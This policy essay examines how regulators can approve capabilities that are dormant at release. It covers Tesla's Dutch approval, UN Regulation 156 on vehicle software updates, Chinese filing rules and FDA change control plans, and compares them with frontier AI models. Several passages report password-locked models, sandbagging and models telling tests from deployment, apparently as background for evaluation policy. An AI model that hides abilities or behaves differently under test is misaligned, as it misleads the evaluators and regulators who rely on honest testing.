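# Approving AI capabilities that are dormant at release and switched on later

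## What a dormant capability is and what a regulator could approve

A dormant capability is something a product does not do for users at release but could do, either then or after a later change. Tesla's driver assistance software in Europe is a recent example. On 10 April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved version 2026.3.6 of what Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). The system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. Tesla planned to send the software over the air to eligible cars already on Dutch roads, where it would stay off until the owner paid, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla's FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026). EU member states may vote on admitting the system, now renamed Tesla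 Assisted Driving, as early as 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

Product approval was developed for things that change little after sale. A regulator examined a design, and the maker could then sell every unit built to it. When a product can gain abilities later, it is harder to say whether a regulator can meaningfully certify one that is still switched off, unfinished or unknown on the day of approval. Activation, the event that ends an ability's dormancy, may be an update, a changed setting or a granted permission.

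The question matters a good deal for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. Developers keep changing a model long after the expensive first stage of training. They fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. They also build scaffolding around it, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing part of the improvement in AI capabilities comes from techniques applied after initial training, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights,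 so testers have to draw them out by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning, which is called elicitation.

### Four kinds of dormancy

The simplest kind is a finished function that is switched off. Tesla's software was in this state between the download and the payment, when the complete code was in the car and a change of setting would start it. An AI company does much the same when it builds web browsing into a chatbot and leaves it off until a customer's administrator turns it on. Researchers also make a laboratory version, called password locking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes training a model to answer correctly when a certain string of text appears in the prompt and to underperform when it does not. The ability is in the weights either way, but a tester without the string sees only a weak model.

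Makers can also fit equipment before its function exists. A car may carry cameras and a computer for years before anyone finishes the software that will use them. According to newmobility.news, Elon Musk promised that cars already on the road could benefit from later upgrades. Before April, European cars had the equipment but still had to receive the approved version by update, and RDW stresses that European and American Teslas run different software. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to describe the European system before April as a capability that was already on the vehicles and that nobody could legally use. The same car went through two kinds of dormancy, first when its hardware lacked the software and then when the finished software was inactive until someone paid for it. The nearest AI example is a model released with a general interface for calling outside programs before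 anyone has written the programs it will call. The match is loose because a general-purpose interface reveals much less about its eventual use than a camera behind a windscreen does.

Other abilities are present in the product without anyone knowing. Suppose a watch has a pulse sensor, sold for counting heartbeats, and somebody later finds that its signal also reveals an irregular heart rhythm. Such surprises happen occasionally with physical devices, but they are common enough with AI models that Bengio and colleagues have a glossary entry for "emergent capabilities", which arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

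Abilities can also go unnoticed because of weak elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail a task without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers supply better elicitation. It also cites METR's finding that, for certain tasks in which a model acts over many steps, the choice of elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), which examines the gap between what models have learned and what they show under standard prompting, includes a small exploratory test with 30 trials per model. When researchers explicitly asked three models for a type of solution that does not rely on cause and effect, the models supplied it in 80 to 87% of attempts. The test can show that the ability is there, but not how often it would appear unasked.

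A later change can also add an ability that was missing at release. A car owner might wire in a third-party controller that works the steering motor, giving the car a function its maker never planned. AI models can gain abilities in at least three such ways: fine-tuning, new scaffolding and more computing per answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* tried to compare such improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing in the first stage of training to get the same rise in a test score. If a new scaffold raises a score as much as five times the training computing would, the gain is 5. Typical gains ranged from 5 to 30 across tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The one-time cost was always under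 10% of the original training cost and often under 0.1%, although some methods made each answer up to about 100 times more expensive to produce. The survey predates today's reasoning models, so its numbers are better treated as historical than current.

Using more computing per answer is hard to classify, because it changes nothing in the model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. AISI cautions that the result may not carry over to other fields. The Decoder reports that success rates in AISI's tests across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent with larger budgets. A bigger budget could be seen as adding an ability or as uncovering one. A tester with enough money could have found the ability in the product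 as released, which is a reason to call it undiscovered. But if users could not afford such a budget at release and easily can two years later, their situation has changed just as it would with an update. Regulators may have to settle the question by convention, for instance by setting how much effort a maker must put into looking for such abilities.

### What a regulator could approve

There are two basic ways to let vehicles onto the road. Under type approval, which the EU uses, an authority approves a design or system in advance, and the approval covers every unit built to it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks once the vehicles are in use. RDW alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components, and it treats a driver assistance system as a component.

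Type approval puts the regulator's decision before the sale, but that still leaves open what the decision is about. There are at least four candidates:

- The product as shipped. The regulator assesses the version in front of it for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose with stated users and conditions. A function that is switched off may get no scrutiny at all unless the regulator asks the maker to turn it on.
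- The maker's process for changing the product. The regulator inspects how the company designs, tests, records and distributes its updates, and then lets individual updates through unseen. It is relying on the company's competence, and may never examine the new abilities themselves.
- A list of future changes. The maker describes in advance what it means to change and how it will check each change, and anything that stays within the description needs no new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such lists for medical devices under the name of predetermined change control plans.
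- Each activation. The ability stays off until the regulator has assessed it in finished form.

A regulator can combine these. In the Tesla case, the RDW approved a system for cars that were already on the road, so in practice it approved an activation. The RDW has since assessed and approved changes to the system, including its new name on the in-car display and in the manual.

The four approaches differ in how much work they create and in when the regulator needs information. Approving each activation requires the least foresight and the most labour, and a company that updates its software every few weeks would always be waiting for an approval. Approving a list of future changes requires the maker to describe abilities that may not exist yet. Approving the process requires less foresight about particular abilities, but the regulator also knows less about them. AI complicates all four approaches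 because the maker does not perform every activation. A customer who writes better scaffolding for a model can make a new ability available without asking the developer or a regulator.

### Three tests for a dormant capability

Whether any of these approvals can work depends a good deal on the capability. Three tests help sort the cases, and a capability can pass one and fail another.

A dormant capability has to be named in advance, precisely enough that an outsider could later tell whether a given change falls under it. "Steering on city streets while the driver watches the road" would probably be precise enough, but "better reasoning" would not, since it covers both better tax advice and better help with a cyberattack. Switched-off functions are easy to name because somebody designed them. Undiscovered abilities are harder, and the developer may be no better placed to name them than the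 regulator. Bengio and colleagues conclude that how and why models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict, even for the people who build them. A regulator can still name a category of concern, such as help with making biological weapons, without knowing whether a particular model has the ability.

Testing a dormant capability before activation requires a working form of it, or something close to it, and conditions that resemble real use. The RDW had both for Tesla's system and spent more than 3,000 hours testing it on tracks and public roads, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. If the maker has fitted only the equipment, there is no function to test yet.

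AI developers can usually run the model, but the results are harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use. Models also now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, and in experiments some models have scored below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A few dangerous abilities are hard to test because the test itself might require the model to do something dangerous.

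Whether someone can keep a capability off until approval is a separate question from whether they can later withdraw it from people who have come to rely on it. A carmaker that unlocks a function when a customer pays can evidently keep it off until then. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is in a similar position. It can withhold a tool or close an account, and it can offer customers fine-tuning without giving them the weights.

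Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can download them, train the model further and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops many casual users, but determined people keep theirs, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Theft of the weights would have the same effect, although no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

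### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A reader can learn from a rule's text who has to do what and which of the four things the regulator approves, but not whether people comply or whether an inspector would notice a breach.

Approval records are better evidence of practice because they show what a regulator accepted and on what conditions, but they often contain little detail. The RDW says it cannot always answer substantive questions because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during type approval. When it cannot answer, outsiders know that an approval exists and roughly how much testing preceded it, but they cannot check the reasoning.

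An accident report can show step by step how a function came on and did harm, and one good report is enough to prove that a failure of that type is possible. Such reports are a poor guide to frequency, because investigators take up serious cases, not uneventful activations. A clean record only puts an upper limit on the incident rate. The RDW counted about 24 million kilometres driven with Tesla's system, by nearly 40,000 cars, without a relevant incident. Dividing three by that distance, the usual rule of thumb for zero events, gives an upper limit of about one incident per 8 million kilometres at 95% confidence, assuming steady conditions and complete reporting. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that among ordinary drivers, so the figure is not yet much use for judging the risk of death.

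If an AI model performs a task in a test, it has the ability under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that tests that vary only the input therefore give a lower bound on capability. It also cites an argument by Che and colleagues that testers get more cautious, upper-bound estimates by tampering with the weights or with the model's internal activity while it runs. "Upper bound" is probably too strong if it suggests a guarantee, because someone may later find a better method of tampering. Many of these experiments also use password-locked models, in which the researchers hid the ability themselves and know what they are looking for. An ability that nobody planted could be harder to find, and the testers would have no known answer to check their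 results against.

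## What vehicle rules say about functions enabled after approval

UN Regulation 156 is the main international rule on changing a vehicle's software after sale. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the EU's Official Journal published it that March as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, where governments negotiate vehicle rules. Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, wrote that carmakers were interested because they intended to add new functions, including driver assistance, to cars already registered. At the time, Zastrow chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association.

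The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicle types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by VCA, the British approval authority. Since July 2026 the regulation has also applied to new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect type-approved characteristics. Great Britain began applying it to new types in June 2026, on the timetable in VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

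### Two approvals and a software number

Regulation 156 requires a maker to get two approvals, one of which is for the company itself. For this approval, the maker describes its software update management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to prepare and deliver updates, and signs a declaration that it has the necessary processes. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority may check the company again at any time and withdraw the certificate, and the maker must report changes that affect it. When a certificate expires, the vehicle approvals that depended on it stay valid. VCA describes the work as auditing, done through documents and interviews, and very different from conventional vehicle regulation.

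The other approval is for the vehicle type. The authority, or a testing organisation called a technical service, examines a sample vehicle to check whether the maker has built in the protections it documented. The vehicle must resist tampered updates. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The maker must also show that it can tell users beforehand what an update will change.

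Neither approval assesses any particular function. Steering, braking and lane keeping have their own regulations, so one car holds many approvals, and its software keeps changing after they are granted. The RXSWIN is meant to keep the approvals matched to the software. It stands for "Regulation X Software Identification Number", where X is the number of the regulation. An R79SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to a car's approval under Regulation 79, on steering. The maker chooses the identification number and keeps a register of the software versions it covers, with checksums or similar data to confirm which version a system has installed. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. In the regulation's original version, a maker could instead leave the number off the car and declare the software versions to the authority.

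An RXSWIN identifies the approval that the maker believes its software falls under, rather than the software version. The maker has to change it only when new software leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval. If an update doesn't affect the approval, the number should stay the same, according to the Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues' *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), which applies the UN group's guidance to India's counterpart of the regulation. Ten successive versions of the steering software could therefore share one R79SWIN.

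### Whether switching on installed code counts as an update

The procedure starts with a "software update", so the definition of that term matters for dormant capabilities. Paragraph 2.3 of *UN Regulation No. 156* (Glama's copy of the English text) defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters". Paragraph 2.4 defines "execution" as installing and activating a downloaded update.

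The word "including" could mean that a change of settings is itself one kind of update, or only that a new version may bring changed settings with it. The Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), is closer to "a new version that entails a change of the configuration parameters". Taken literally, that would exclude a bug fix that changes no settings, which can hardly be the intention. Both Official Journal texts are for information only, and the UN's own document is binding. The first reading seems more plausible, partly because paragraph 2.8 counts data as well as instructions as software, and a stored setting is data.

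Take a lane-changing function that was already installed, but off, on the day of approval. There are several ways to turn it on:

- The maker sends a small package that changes a stored setting. On the broader reading this is a software update, even though no new code arrives.
- The customer pays, and the maker's server sends a permission that the car stores. This is probably an update too, although a maker could argue that a permission is neither a package nor a new version.
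- The car asks the server at the start of each trip whether the owner has a subscription. Nothing in the car need change except the answer it receives, and it is hard to find an update here at all.
- The driver switches the function on in a menu that was there from the beginning. This does not look like an update on either reading.

The definition of execution in paragraph 2.4 is of limited help because it refers to activating the update, and a function inside an activated update can stay off. If a March update installs a function in its off state and a customer unlocks it in June, execution arguably ended in March. The maker would still have had to assess the March update, since it added something that was absent at type approval. The gap is therefore limited to code that was already in the car when the authority approved it and that the maker later unlocks other than through an update.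 Even then, the steering approval has its own limits, and a maker that unlocked a steering function the authority had never seen would probably breach them, however Regulation 156 defines its terms.

### The assessment the maker has to make

Paragraph 7.1.1.9 deals most directly with dormant capabilities. The maker must have a process to assess, identify and record whether an update will "add, alter or enable any functions that were not present, or enabled" at type approval. The same process has to catch updates that alter or disable other parameters or functions defined in legislation. As part of the assessment the maker considers whether:

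- entries in the information package, the file behind the approval, will need to change;
- the test results no longer cover the vehicle after the modification;
- any change to the vehicle's functions will affect its type approval.

The drafters thus anticipated functions that are installed but switched off, and treated them the same way as functions added later. The duty to assess also covers unregulated functions. A maker should log both a new video game for the central screen and a new steering function, then distinguish them by answering the three questions.

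Paragraph 7.1.1.10 also requires the maker to assess whether an update will add or alter functionality compared with the day the vehicle was registered. Registration can come years after type approval. A car built late in a model's life may leave the factory with functions the type lacked when first approved, and its owner will care about changes since purchase.

Paragraph 7.1.2.5 requires the maker to record each update's purpose, the systems or functions it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether the update affects the requirements or parameters behind that approval. The maker must also record whether it sought approval, how and under what conditions the update can run, and confirmation that the update is safe, secure and has passed verification and validation. An auditor can therefore see when a maker did not seek approval. The paragraph does not separately require the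 maker's reasons for not seeking it, although a careful maker would have them in its assessment.

The working group's non-binding guidance explains most clearly when a maker must contact the authority about an update. If the update doesn't affect the compliance of any type-approved system, the maker may send it out without contacting the authority, provided that the process is safe and the maker documents the changes. If the update may or will affect compliance, the maker has to seek an extension or a new approval for the affected system. "May" sets a low threshold, so a maker in doubt should ask. The authority periodically audits a sample of the records to check whether the maker decided correctly, and the guidance singles out updates that the maker chose not to notify.

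Section 8 of the regulation sets out its own procedure for extending an approval. The maker must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type that affects its technical performance or the documentation the regulation requires. The authority can then accept that the modified type still complies, or demand a further test report. It confirms, extends or refuses the approval, gives any extension a serial number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. This procedure covers only the approval for update processes, so it doesn't require the maker to report every new function. A new steering function goes through the corresponding procedure for the steering approval. In both cases the maker first judges what its modification affects.

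### One update from assessment to approval

Suppose a hatchback received its steering approval with lane keeping only. Its computer also held finished code for automatic lane changes, which the maker had left switched off. Two years later, the maker prepares an update that fixes a radio fault and turns on automatic lane changes.

1. The maker checks that its certificate is still valid and that its Regulation 156 approval covers the hatchback.
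2. Engineers trace which other systems the update touches. Lane changing involves the steering, the indicators and perhaps the brakes. The working group accepts that no process will find every such dependency.
3. The engineers work through paragraph 7.1.1.9. The radio fix raises no concern. For lane changes, the information package describes only lane keeping, the original tests never included a lane change, and the new function affects a system with its own approval.
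4. The maker records all this and applies to the authority that granted the steering approval.
5. A technical service tests the function, and the authority extends the approval or refuses.
6. After an extension, the maker changes the R79SWIN from, say, 0007 to 0008. It checks the last known configuration of each target car, informs the owners and sends the update.

Zastrow's slides describe a similar process for a steering update. The R79SWIN changes from 0023 to 0024, the approval certificate goes from extension 00 to extension 01, and the maker tells the authorities that cars already on the road may have the new software. Inspectors can later check at a periodic inspection whether a car's software is authorised.

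The route depends heavily on the engineers' judgement in the third step. If they had decided that a lane change was a minor refinement of lane keeping and that the existing test results still covered it, the maker could have sent the update under the guidance without telling anyone. The R79SWIN would have stayed at 0007, and an inspector reading it through the diagnostic port would have seen an authorised number. The authority might have found out from an audit, a complaint or a crash.

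So the authority decides whether a function passes, but the maker usually decides whether the authority looks at it. This is defensible, because a carmaker may send out dozens of updates a year, most of them routine, and examining each one would delay security fixes along with everything else. But if the maker wrongly answers "no" in the third step, the authority doesn't carry out the check that would have caught the mistake.

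### The 01 series and the disputes of 2026

Governments have since revised the regulation, mainly its provisions on RXSWINs. An early draft from April 2024 would have made these numbers mandatory and let countries phase out the first registration of vehicles without them by 2028, according to *UN R156* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The same entry records that delegates adopted the final "01 series of amendments" in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. No country applying the regulation objected in the next six months, and the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

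The new series leaves less room for software that no RXSWIN covers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a working group document that sets out one reading, under which a maker that updates registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the update process, except where it plans no updates to the system. A question about the scope of this duty reached the working group, which suggests that the text was not obvious to those who have to apply it.

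Most of the regulations on individual systems were written before RXSWINs existed, and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about how to add the numbers to those regulations. France presented this work in February to a UN group that deals with noise and tyres. OICA doubted that RXSWIN provisions in each regulation would add much and warned of circular references with Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). France replied that the World Forum, the parent body, had set no deadline but wanted the work done in good time.

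The proposal that followed covers thirteen regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), makers could obtain approvals that distinguish the software in registered vehicles from the software in new ones. They could also extend an approval for older cars without restarting production of the model, at least on paper. Both changes address practical difficulties with type approval, which traditionally describes what a maker is producing now, whereas an update may be for a car that went out of production years ago.

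GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists further changes that would remove the amendments to Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and drop a requirement that automated lane-keeping and driver assistance systems comply with the 01 series or later. The second change is more relevant here because those are the systems in which makers are most likely to enable important functions after sale. In September the responsible working party left the matter open and asked for a revised document at its next session.

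A separate dispute concerns who should issue the company certificate. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle, and proposed requiring the same authority for both. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises Britain's objection that a management system covers a whole company and many carmakers use several approval authorities. In September 2025, several delegations had already spoken against automatic mutual recognition of these certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Germany's concern seems well founded, because the authority approving the vehicle relies on the carmaker to recognise which updates need approval. If another country's authority examined that ability, the approving authority is relying on an audit it did not perform.

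### The United States and China

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so there is no government-approved version for an update to change. A maker does not need permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to enable a new function in cars it has sold. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, however, NHTSA can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. A maker that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the cars free of charge, and the fix can be another update.

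In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a function added in an earlier update let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla disabled the function in another update, but by then it had been on public roads for more than a year. In a recall, the regulator can judge a working function and real driving data, which an authority assessing an unfinished function doesn't have. However, other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

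China combines product approval with a filing for each update. In 2021 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred makers from adding or updating automated driving functions by software without approval. Under filing rules from 2022, a maker can proceed after filing if the update does not change technical performance in areas such as safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection. An update that does change it needs evidence that the vehicle still complies. An update that involves automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system rather than the driver handles the driving task under set conditions, needs the ministry's approval. In February 2025 the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation tightened supervision of updates and told makers not to use them to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to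 new vehicle types since January 2026.

The Chinese maker still has to classify its own update, but it must file that classification with the government before the software reaches the cars. Under Regulation 156, a maker's decision not to seek approval can stay in its own files until an auditor happens to select it. A ministry that receives thousands of filings may not read each one closely, but filing still makes a false description riskier because the maker has submitted it to a regulator in advance.

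### What rests on the maker's judgement

In a country that applies Regulation 156, a vehicle's maker has passed an audit of its update process within the past three years, or had done so when the authority approved the vehicle type. The maker must assess whether each update enables a function that was off at approval, and keep a record that an authority can demand. The regulation does not ensure that the maker assesses this correctly, and the initial audit is weak evidence that it will. For several processes, such as matching software versions to an RXSWIN or tracing dependencies between systems, the working group's manual accepts a demonstration with dummy data. Such a demonstration can show that the procedure exists and runs, but not how the company will classify a profitable function that might fail its tests.

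Later audits are better evidence because they deal with real decisions, but they depend on sampling. Suppose one of a maker's 400 update records contains a wrong decision not to seek approval. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has a 5% chance of opening that one. If ten records contain wrong decisions, the chance of opening at least one of them rises to about 40%. An auditor can improve these odds by concentrating on updates that affect steering or braking, but has to rely on the maker's descriptions to identify them. A company that deliberately conceals a function, as happened with emissions defeat devices, would presumably describe it as something harmless.

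The RXSWIN has a similar limitation. It changes when the maker obtains an extension, so it cannot show that the maker failed to seek one that was required. It also may not show that someone has unlocked a function. The same code can run with the function on or off, so a checksum that covers the code but not the settings will match in both cases.

A template clause that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces would help with this. It would require makers to give the technical service the software versions and system parameters needed to identify all hardware and software that influences performance, and the test report would list them. If those parameters recorded which functions were off during the test, an inspector could later compare them with the settings in a car on the road. The inspector would still need access to those settings, and if a function checks a subscription on the maker's server, some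 of them are not in the car.

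## What the FDA lets a device maker change without asking again

American makers of medical devices face much the same decision about an update as carmakers do under Regulation 156. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) filing, which shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The maker has to file again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). If a device needs full premarket approval, usually because its risks are higher, the maker has to file a supplement for nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

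The FDA's rules on device changes work tolerably well for a redesigned catheter but less well for software that learns from data, because makers want to retrain it as they collect more cases, and each retraining can alter the output for any patient. In 2019 the FDA approved "locked" algorithms, which stay fixed after approval, and reviewed each later update separately, according to *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) points out that a model that never changes can also put patients at risk, and it identified only six FDA-authorised AI devices whose makers had retrained the model. Medical ethicists call the choice between a locked algorithm and a changing one "the update problem", according to *Data over dialogue* (2025).

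### The statute and the guidance

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4). Under this section, a maker needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The FDA can accept a plan only if the device is already safe and effective without the planned changes. A device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to the predicate after the change.

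FDA officials explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that Section 515C covers every type of device and that a predetermined change control plan is optional. The FDA published draft guidance for devices in general in August 2024. Its guidance for AI-enabled software is further along, with a draft in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version stayed close to the draft and that the most noteworthy change was a broader title, which covers AI as a whole instead of only machine learning.

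The FDA reissued the AI guidance on 18 August 2025. The December version was already final, although *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) treats the reissue as the point when "initial" guidance became final. The FDA's page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, with the flowchart and the six examples on the same pages as before. The reissue therefore seems to have left the policy unchanged.

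Since February 2026, device makers have had to carry out planned changes under a revised rule on quality systems, aligned with the international standard ISO 13485. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national authorities coordinate their rules, also finalised a document in 2026 on how other regulators could adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for changes planned at the first assessment.

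### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends and the performance it expects afterwards. FDA reviewers want a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The maker has to state how often it expects to update, whether updates will be automatic or a person will decide on each one, and whether every device will get the same change. If a hospital gets a version tuned to its own patients, for example, the plan has to explain what local conditions justify the difference. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests boundaries that limit how much the software can change by itself.

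The modification protocol is the longest part. For every listed change, it covers four things:

- **Data.** The maker describes how it will collect new cases, who or what will determine the correct answer for each, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. The test cases should represent the intended patients and should generally come from different sites than the training cases.
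- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured shift in the patients.
- **Performance tests.** The maker fixes the study design, the metrics, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and checks that functions it did not mean to change still meet their specifications.
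- **Update procedure.** This covers how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how the labelling changes and how the maker monitors the device afterwards. Monitoring may include criteria for going back to an earlier version.

The FDA suggests a table that matches each change to its methods, so that a reviewer can quickly spot any change without a test.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change by itself, how the changes affect one another, and the effect of making them all. It should catch bad interactions between changes that are harmless individually. In a hypothetical case, a maker increases an alarm's sensitivity and also extends it to a noisier sensor. Each change might pass alone, but together they could produce more false alarms than nurses can answer.

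### Which changes qualify

FDA guidance lists three types of change that may suit a plan. Makers can improve measured performance by retraining on the same kind of input. They can let the device accept input from new sources, such as another manufacturer's scanner, and, to a limited extent, new types of input, such as the patient's age. They can also adapt the device to a particular group within the population it already serves, once they have enough data on that group.

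Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. Section 515C does not contain the words "intended use", but the FDA derives the limit from it. For 510(k) devices the derivation is fairly direct, because a device with a different intended use would no longer match its predicate. Changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the maker labels the device, because the FDA thinks most changes to the indications would be hard to assess before they exist. The agency does allow for a few, such as naming an additional compatible device.

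The FDA's hypothetical examples show how tight the limits are. A maker of software that analyses skin lesions may extend it to two more smartphones if their cameras meet the minimum specifications in its plan. But it needs a new submission to add a thermographic camera or to offer a version for patients instead of doctors. A maker whose software checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays cannot use its plan to add detection of a collapsed lung, even if the new function is just as accurate as the old one. Under the August 2024 draft for all devices, a move from prescription to over-the-counter sale would also generally need a new submission, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*.

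### When a change fails, or the plan has to change

If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the maker to record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if an analysis shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a computer breakdown in the test laboratory. Abandoning a planned change has no regulatory consequences.

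A significant change that the maker did not list in its plan, or did not carry out as the plan described, probably needs a new submission. In one FDA example, a maker of ventilator software retrains it for a patient group listed in the plan but has to use a different method for establishing the correct answers. The maker has to file a new submission because the plan did not include that method. Departing from a plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it unlawful to sell and allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction.

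Changing the plan itself usually takes a new submission too, because loosening a test in the plan could matter as much to patients as changing the software. The FDA then focuses its review on what is new. A shorter form of 510(k) may be enough if there are well-established methods for evaluating the revision. The agency does not intend to review updates already made under the old plan again, but it wants a summary of them. If a maker and the FDA cannot agree on an initial plan, the maker can withdraw it, and the FDA may still authorise the device without one.

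### A worked example

One of the FDA examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. One change in its plan is to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The fall in false alarms must be statistically significant, and the new version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

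The FDA uses letters for the thresholds, y% for the original sensitivity and z% for the margin, but expects real plans to contain numbers wherever possible. Suppose y is 92% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 episodes. The original catches 920 and the retrained version catches 915, a loss of half a point. The true loss could be smaller or larger because of chance, so the maker calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, which runs from a loss of about 2.9 points to a gain of about 1.9. The worst plausible loss is just inside the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can update the labelling, inform users, file the records in its own quality system and release the new version without a submission.

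With only 400 episodes per version and the same two percentages, the interval would extend to a loss of about 4.3 points and the change would fail. The size of the test set is therefore part of the approval in practice, and a reviewer who looked only at the margin would know little about which changes could pass.

In the FDA's other scenario for this device, the maker retrains the model and finds that false alarms and sensitivity are unchanged, but the model can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker must file a new submission to add prediction to the device's indications, because the plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it.

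This scenario is the closest the guidance comes to an undiscovered capability. The FDA's answer is clear if the maker wants to advertise the ability, but less clear if the maker releases the retrained model without mentioning prediction and the alarm starts to sound earlier. A conscientious maker would probably call the FDA in that case. The planned tests would not necessarily reveal the change, since they measure false alarms and sensitivity at onset.

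### Advance approval with a test attached

To authorise a plan, the FDA must decide on the device and on each change the plan lists. It therefore approves a change before anyone has made it, on the condition that the result passes a test the agency has also seen. This is a stronger check than an audit of the company's general procedures. Like a carmaker under Regulation 156, a device maker with a plan judges its own update, but it can compare the result with a number it agreed with the FDA before the retraining.

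The method works when the maker can name an improvement and measure it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats these plans as central to regulating medical AI agents that rewrite themselves after deployment. That seems too hopeful under the current guidance. Developers cannot supply a short list of specific changes in advance for an agent that decides for itself what to learn next, unless they give up most of what makes it self-evolving.

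Device makers often complain that plans are too narrow to be worth the trouble. A maker has to forecast its development work, agree on the details with the FDA and stick to them. Brown, quoted in RAPS's *PCCPs*, advised companies to think five or more years ahead and to consider whether an unusual plan could take two rounds of advance consultation. Oyster, interviewed for Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, doubted whether a plan would be less work than getting another clearance later.

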